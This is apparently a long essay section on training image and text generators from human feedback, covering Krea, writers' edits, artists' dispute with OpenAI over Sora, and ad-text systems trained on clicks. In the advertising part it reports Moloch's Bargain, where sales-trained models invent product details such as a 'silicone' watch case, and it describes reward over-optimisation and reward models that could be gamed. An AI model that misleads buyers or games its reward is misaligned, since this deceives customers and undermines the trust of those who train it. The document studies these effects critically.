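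The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *the rise of opinionated models* compares three of Krea's pictures with OpenAI's for the same requests. It describes OpenAI's picture of a cat as more correct and Krea's as more appealing, but that is one person's opinion. A proper test would train two copies of the same generator on the same number of comparisons, one with comparisons made by a single person and the other with comparisons made by many people, and then ask new viewers which pictures they prefer. Even if Krea is right about averaging, the biased filter could cause much of the AI look.

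In 2026 Krea changed its goal from one strong style to many. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a generator meant for exploring. The team used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, since a filter may reject a photograph that was blurred on purpose. They also excluded AI-generated pictures from the first stage of training, because even a small proportion affected the results. For fine-tuning, they selected small sets of pictures by hand, trained separate versions of the generator for different visual domains, and merged the versions. Later merges helped less because the improvements began to conflict, roughly as one would expect from Krea's argument about mixed tastes.

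Lee and colleagues also found that collecting varied examples isn't enough to keep a model's pictures varied. Krea 2 includes a language model that expands a user's short request into a detailed one. When they trained it on the quality of the resulting pictures, it tended to settle on one safe style. They added a reward for variety within each group of pictures and had to keep it throughout training, because the variety disappeared again whenever they made the reward too small.

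### Learning from writers' corrections

In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to correct 1,057 paragraphs of prose written by three language models. The writers largely agreed on what was wrong, and the researchers sorted the faults into seven kinds: clichés, unnecessary exposition, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of specific detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

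Suppose a model writes "Her heart pounded in her chest as a wave of dread washed over her", and a writer cuts everything after "pounded". The edit shows which words were at fault and that they needed no replacement, whereas a rating would have recorded only that the paragraph was mediocre. Since the rest of the paragraph stays the same, a model trained on both versions can't easily attribute the improvement to the subject or the plot.

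Expert judges mostly preferred the paragraphs that other experts had edited. Having a language model find and fix the same kinds of fault also helped, though less.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, used the edits to train a reward model. The researchers paired each original paragraph with its edited version, which they labelled as better. They presented every pair in both orders so the model couldn't learn to always pick the second paragraph. In tests, the model agreed with 74% of 4,729 judgements of writing from five collections, while most of the general language models they tried did little better than guessing.

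They also used the reward model to choose among a language model's revisions of its own drafts. Nine experienced writers, who compared the texts without seeing the scores, preferred the higher-scoring one 66% of the time, and 72% of the time when the scores differed by more than a point. These are respectable results for a reward model trained on about a thousand edited paragraphs.

The reward model may have learned to recognise traces of machine writing rather than quality. In every training pair, a person had worked on only the winning paragraph, so a model that merely detected those traces would have done very well. It might also agree fairly often with professional writers, since trained writers in the experiment on imitating well-known authors tended to reject passages that a detector flagged. But it would be of little use for choosing between two human drafts, and a generator trained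 on its scores might learn to hide the traces without writing any better. Adding pairs in which a writer had deliberately made a paragraph worse would help to show whether the model had learned to judge quality.

A few edits may not be enough to fix a text whose whole voice is wrong. In that same experiment, trained writers came to slightly prefer the machine's prose after the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works. Those works demonstrate choices of subject, rhythm and structure that nobody would make by correcting one paragraph at a time.

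### What laboratories ask of artists

Contractors such as Scale AI hire writers by the hour or by the task to write sample answers, rank a model's answers and correct them. In 2023 the magazine *Rest of World* found Scale AI and another contractor, Appen, advertising for poets, novelists and playwrights. A developer can count this work and pay for it by the piece. Exploration is harder to price, because an artist may spend a week discovering that a video generator is good at something nobody had thought to ask for, and the only record may be a film or a remark in a group chat.

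This was part of the background to a dispute over Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In late 2024 OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access. On 26 November some of them published a tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anybody make videos with Sora. In an open letter, they said that hundreds of artists were testing Sora and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, and that only a few would have their films screened, for minimal compensation. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They called the arrangement "art washing" but said they did not oppose AI as a tool for artists.

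OpenAI suspended access within hours. It replied that nobody had to take part, give feedback or use the tool. It said the artists had helped it prioritise features and safeguards, and that it would keep supporting artists with free access, grants and events. It released Sora to paying customers two weeks later.

OpenAI's reply supports the artists' claim that their work was useful, even if it was voluntary. But helping to prioritize features is different from providing training data, and the public exchange doesn't show whether OpenAI trained Sora on the artists' videos or opinions.

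Since then, some developers have worked with smaller groups on particular projects. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with Primordial Soup, the film-maker Darren Aronofsky's studio, to make three short films using DeepMind's video generator, Veo. The film-makers get tools and technical help, and the researchers see what the tools can't yet do. In such announcements, developers seldom disclose what the artists earn or whether their work is used for training.

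Lee and colleagues report that all the human comparisons in the final round of Krea's preference training came from people in the company who knew the generator's quirks. For the model that expands requests, Krea also used internal downvotes, bug reports and requests that staff had rewritten by hand. This keeps the judgement close to the people building the generator, but a small group then decides what counts as an improvement.

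### Whether a few experts widen the search

A few experts can widen a search if they know different things. Suppose an audience would enjoy a hundred styles of illustration, and each expert can recognise ten of them. If ten experts each know a random ten, they will cover about 65 styles between them. If they all went to the same school and know the same ten, they will cover only those ten, and hiring more experts from that school won't add any.

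The strong agreement among trained writers can be a sign that they notice real faults, but it also suggests that they share habits. The seven kinds of fault that the professional writers corrected are much the same as those that students are taught to avoid in a creative-writing course. Readers of romance or fantasy may enjoy some purple prose, and a generator trained on these edits would give them less of it. The LAION predictor is a more serious case, because its raters' habits affected the training data of later generators.

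If developers average the experts' choices into one score, they lose much of the benefit of asking several people. They could instead keep a separate model for each expert, or let users pick a style by supplying a picture, as Krea 2 does. *Position* accepts that a population has an average taste but objects to making every generator follow it strictly. Offering many generators tuned to different tastes might solve that problem if users can find the one that suits them, whereas a single one would only replace the average with one person's preference.

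Experts are probably most useful for finding possibilities, and the audience for deciding which to keep. A publisher could ask five art directors with different backgrounds to develop covers separately, then show the results to readers of that kind of book. Similarly, a Picbreeder user could publish a picture that nobody had asked for, and other users evolved new pictures from it only if they found it interesting.

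## Advertising, where clicks stand in for judgement

Most people who see an advertisement never give an opinion of it. They scroll past or click, and the platform counts the clicks. Developers can therefore measure how thousands or millions of people respond in everyday life, which nobody can do for short stories. But advertisers usually want people to buy something, and often to think well of the brand for years afterwards, and a click is only an early step towards either.

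### From attention to regard

An advertisement has to get someone's attention, then a click, a purchase, and perhaps lasting regard for the brand. Measuring any one of these steps leaves out part of what the advertiser cares about.

Platforms record an impression when an advertisement appears on a screen, whether or not anyone looks at it. Someone who reads the advertisement and buys the product in a shop a month later counts the same as someone who never noticed it. Clicks are also rare. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran nearly 2,000 advertisements on the social network X for 20 days and got 7,546 clicks from 4.9 million impressions, or fewer than four clicks per advertisement. Advertisements with better-rated text tended to have higher click-through rates, so clicks do reflect opinions to some extent.

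People click for reasons that have little to do with buying, such as curiosity or a slip of the thumb. The number of purchases depends on the click-through rate (CTR) multiplied by the share of clickers who buy, and a text can raise the first while lowering the second. These figures are invented:

| Text | CTR | Clickers who buy | Purchases per 100,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe these shoes" | 4% | 1% | 40 |
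| "Waterproof running shoes, £80" | 2% | 3% | 60 |

A generator trained on clicks would learn to write the first text, which sells less.

A purchase that follows a click may not be due to the advertisement either. In 2012 eBay stopped paying two American search engines to show its advertisements to people who searched for "eBay". The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that clicks on the free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks, so nearly all of those people would have visited eBay without the advertisements.

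Regard for a brand is the hardest effect to trace to any one advertisement. A steep discount or an exaggerated promise can produce a sale and a customer who never returns. Les Binet and Peter Field studied British campaigns entered for an effectiveness award, and argued in *The Long and the Short of It* (2013) that the campaigns that raise sales most in the short term are often not those that build a brand over years. Their sample favours successful campaigns, but even if they were wrong, it would be hard to train a model on brand reputation. By the time a developer could measure it, people would have seen hundreds of the brand's advertisements, and no record would show which wording had helped.

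### How Meta trained AdLlama

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to write ad text that people click on. In a feature called Text Generation, an advertiser types a text, such as an invitation to visit a bookshop at the weekend, and the model suggests other versions. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of one advertisement. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that do best.

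When Meta released the feature in November 2023, its model had been trained only to imitate advertisements rewritten by a larger language model, which followed instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". A second model learned to imitate rewrites by paid writers as well, and further training turned it into AdLlama.

Many advertisers were already writing several texts for one advertisement while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. For training data, Meta collected about 7 million pairs of these texts, each text with at least 2,000 impressions, and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. It then fitted a reward model to the pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

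They also tried fitting a reward model to the raw click-through rates, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. A raw rate depends heavily on things other than the words. Suppose restaurants typically get 4% and estate agents 1%. A model can predict those rates quite well just by recognising which business a text is for, and still have no idea which of two texts would suit a restaurant better. Pairs remove this shortcut. If the logarithm of an advertisement's CTR is $a+t$, where $a$ covers everything the two versions share and $t$ is the effect of the wording, then

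$$\log \text{CTR}_1-\log \text{CTR}_2=(a+t_1)-(a+t_2)=t_1-t_2$$

The cancellation may not be perfect. Meta's system was choosing which version to show while it collected the clicks, so the two texts may have reached slightly different people.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher CTR about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its apparent errors come from luck in the clicks. If two texts have true CTRs of 3% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 impressions, the better one will come out ahead only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect model would be marked wrong about 30% of the time. A small advantage can still be useful when training applies it to many texts.

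Training used the usual reward with a KL penalty. It also subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for each token, because the model otherwise tended to write overly long texts.

The model was still over-optimised, because after a certain number of steps its texts became repetitive or irrelevant even as the score kept rising. To decide which version of the model to keep, Jiang and colleagues used a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare a small number of texts. Human judgement therefore still helped to decide when to stop, although the reward came from clicks.

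### The ten-week trial

Meta tested AdLlama on 34,849 advertisers in the United States from 16 February to 25 April 2024. It randomly assigned each advertiser to AdLlama or the second imitation model, and they created about 640,000 versions of their advertisements. After adjustment for differences such as the advertisers' earlier click-through rates, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%.

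The 95% interval for that gain runs from under 1% to about 13%. Dividing total clicks by total impressions gives a click-through rate of 3.44% for AdLlama against 3.04% for the comparison group, a gain of 13%. It is fairly safe to conclude that AdLlama increased clicks, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Advertisers with AdLlama also made 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, though they did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions better, which seems reasonable. But more versions also give Meta's delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the number of versions rather than their quality.

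The comparison was with an imitation model, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than people. It also left out brand advertisements, which aim to be seen and remembered rather than to get an immediate response, and it measured clicks, not sales. Jiang and colleagues say in a footnote that CTR is a proxy for the true goal, conversions per impression. A conversion is a purchase or another action the advertiser wants, such as signing up. They used clicks because conversions are so rare that their rate is much noisier than CTR.

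A rough calculation shows how much noisier purchases are than clicks. With 2,000 impressions and a CTR of 3%, a text gets about 60 clicks, and that number typically varies by 13% by chance. If 2% of those who click buy, the text gets 1.2 purchases, and that number typically varies by about 90%. Measuring purchases as precisely as clicks would take 50 times as many impressions.

### Learning from a live test

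AdLlama learned from old advertisements written by people, so its training data didn't show how its own texts performed. Alibaba's CTOP, which writes product titles for advertisements on a large shopping platform, learned from a live test of generated titles. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, had a language model write five titles for each of 200,000 products by imitating the style of successful examples. For two weeks, the platform showed these and the existing human-written titles to shoppers, using 5% of its traffic. Each generated title that got a higher CTR than the human one became the winner of a training pair. The generator was then trained with DPO on 500,000 such pairs in a single round, rather than updated with every click.

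The main difficulty is that many titles win by luck. If all six titles for a product were equally good, at least one of the five generated ones would beat the human title about 83% of the time. An early version of the system, trained with ordinary DPO on 50,000 pairs, won only 42.1% of its comparisons with human titles. When the researchers grouped such pairs by how often shoppers had viewed each product, those from rarely viewed products were the least useful for training.

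Chen and colleagues therefore ran an identical test alongside the first and halved a pair's weight unless the same title won both. They also gave more weight to larger wins. In another two-week test, on a million new products, the generated title had a higher CTR than the human one for 60.2% of products, and the average CTR was 4.76% higher. Ordinary DPO on the larger and more varied set of titles already won 56.0% of the time, so the weights account for less than half of the improvement over the early version. The weights also leave a lot of luck in the data, because a title that is no better than its rival will repeat its win half the time, and such pairs still get three quarters of full weight on average.

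Across the whole platform, CTOP has raised the CTR by 1.11% since late 2024, much less than in the test. Revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02%. This is presumably the platform's advertising revenue. If advertisers pay for each click, it will rise about as fast as clicks do, whether or not shoppers buy anything.

### Rewarding purchases and variety

*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system from the Chinese search company Baidu, uses a reward that is closer to what advertisers want than clicks alone. Part of the reward comes from a model trained to predict the share of impressions that lead to both a click and a conversion. Other parts cover length and format, correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules.

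The reward also penalizes repetition, because people respond less to a text they have seen many times, a problem known as text fatigue. The program finds the phrases that appear most often in the generated texts and subtracts points wherever one occurs. The penalty also counteracts mode collapse.

Wang and colleagues added these rewards one at a time and compared the resulting generators after 150 training steps. Higher is better in every column.

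| Rewards | Predicted click and conversion | Variety | Correctness, relevance and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversion added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Correctness, relevance and compliance added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with some penalties tied to particular words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

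Adding the conversion reward more than tripled the predicted rate, but it cut variety by more than half and the last score by a quarter. So rewarding a later step in the chain doesn't protect the qualities that the reward leaves out. The finished system, in the last row, restores them, but its predicted rate is less than half the highest. Some of that highest rate may have come from over-optimisation.

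In live use, RELATE's actual rate of clicks with conversions was 9.19% higher than an older production model's. The rate for a model trained only to imitate selected advertisements was 5.25% higher than the older model's, so RELATE improved on imitation by about 3.7%. People who compared 300 pairs of texts from RELATE and the imitation model preferred RELATE's in 49% of cases and the imitation model's in 9%, and judged the rest equal.

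The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Wang and colleagues measured variety with the same penalty they used in training, and a generator can avoid repeated phrases by rewording the same pitch. To show that viewers tire more slowly, a study would have to follow the same people over several weeks.

### Sales pitches with invented details

If rewarding conversions makes text less correct, a generator may be learning to sell by misleading people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which wrote pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini simulated the customers by playing 20 characters, each of whom read two pitches for a product, gave their thoughts and chose one.

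One method trained the model to imitate the pitches that most characters chose. The other also trained it to predict the characters' thoughts. GPT-4o then checked whether each pitch misrepresented the product. In the table, the gain in "sales" is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50%.

| Model and training | Gain in "sales" (percentage points) | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
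|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, choices only | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and thoughts | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, choices only | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and thoughts | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's sales rose 6.3% when it was trained on choices only, and its misleading pitches rose 14.0% when it was trained on thoughts as well.

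The increases are also small in absolute terms. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, Llama's largest increase would be from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by a larger percentage although its sales hardly changed, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more deception comes with more sales. The effect also differed between models outside sales. In the same experiment with social media posts, training on choices and thoughts nearly tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but reduced Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%.

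Still, one example suggests how the effect could arise. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case doesn't mention what the case is made of. After training on choices, the model's pitch mentions "high-quality materials", and after training on thoughts as well, it describes soft, flexible silicone, which the product description never mentions. Someone choosing between two pitches can't check the material, so an invented detail can win the choice and later disappoint a buyer when the product arrives.

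El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training and one from after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is decent evidence that training on simulated customers can produce pitches that real people prefer. But nobody spent any money, and the result doesn't show that people preferred those pitches because of false claims.

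### Sibling advertisements on Taboola

Clicks can also show how people respond to machine-made pictures when they haven't been told who made them. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied advertisements from Taboola, which places them on news sites such as *USA Today*. In July 2023 Taboola gave its English-language advertisers a free tool that makes pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.

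Advertisers decide when to use the tool, so simply comparing ads with generated and human-made pictures could confuse the effect of a picture with the effect of the campaign around it. Exner and colleagues instead compared generated and human-made pictures within groups of sibling ads, which one advertiser created on the same day for the same campaign, product and web page. They stopped counting each group when its first ad ended, so that successful ads that ran longer didn't count for more. This left 4,633 ads from 202 advertisers, with about 370 million impressions. Press coverage of a later version of the study, such as afaqs!'s *Taboola study finds*, reports more than 500 million.

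The raw CTR was 0.76% for generated pictures and 0.65% for human-made ones. Within groups of siblings there was no clear difference, and the estimate slightly favoured the human-made pictures. This can happen if a larger share of the generated pictures' impressions comes from campaigns that have high CTRs anyway. Suppose one campaign has a CTR of 1% and another 0.5%, whatever the picture. If generated pictures get 60% of their impressions in the first campaign and human-made pictures get 30%, with the rest in the second, their overall CTRs will be 0.80% and 0.65%.

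With all the controls, clicks don't clearly differ, but the 95% interval is fairly wide, from about 13% fewer clicks for generated pictures to 6% more. In campaigns aimed at purchases, the share of clicks that led to a purchase didn't clearly differ either, but that estimate is even less precise.

The average may hide two opposite effects. Five raters judged whether each picture looked human-made or AI-generated. Among pictures that looked definitely human-made, generated ones got about a third more clicks than real ones, but this advantage shrank and then reversed as pictures looked more artificial. This fits the experiments in which readers marked down stories labelled as AI-generated. But the raters may also have been picking out clumsy pictures, which people would avoid whoever made them. Generated pictures scored higher for aesthetics but got no more clicks overall, so a developer couldn't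 safely substitute either measure for the other.

Taboola supplied the data and owns the tool, so it had an interest in the result. AdNews' *Study* says Taboola commissioned the research, while the paper describes a collaboration. But the researchers reported the comparison that removed the tool's apparent lead, which counts in their favour. NYU Stern reports more favourable experiments, in which advertisements made entirely by AI got, at best, 19% more clicks than those made by human experts.

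### When the platform changes the advertisement

AdLlama's texts reached the public only if an advertiser selected them, but some of Meta's other tools can alter an advertisement automatically. In October 2025 *Business Insider* reported complaints from advertisers who had found strange generated pictures running under their names. True Classic, which sells clothes mainly to men, discovered that a generated picture of an elderly woman in an armchair had replaced one of its most successful advertisements. Some advertisers said they had switched off the automatic features and later found them on again. Meta replied that advertisers could review generated images before running them, and that many found the tools valuable.

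An advertiser can object to such a picture without knowing its click-through rate. The woman in the armchair might have attracted plenty of clicks, even if only from people curious about what she was selling. But a company that wants men to associate it with well-fitting T-shirts has good reason to reject the picture. The people who click can't make that judgement, because they don't know what the company wants to be known for.

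Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that AdLlama's reward leaves out advertisers' preferences, such as for a particular tone. They suggest multiplying a text's CTR by the chance that an advertiser would select it. Suppose one text would get a CTR of 3.6% and has a 40% chance of being selected, while another would get 3.2% and has a 60% chance. The second text would get the higher reward, 1.92% compared with 1.44%.

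This would bring the advertiser's opinion back into the training, as long as the advertiser actually made the recorded choices. If a platform makes changes by default and treats silence as consent, it would record an advertiser who never noticed the woman in the armchair as having chosen her.
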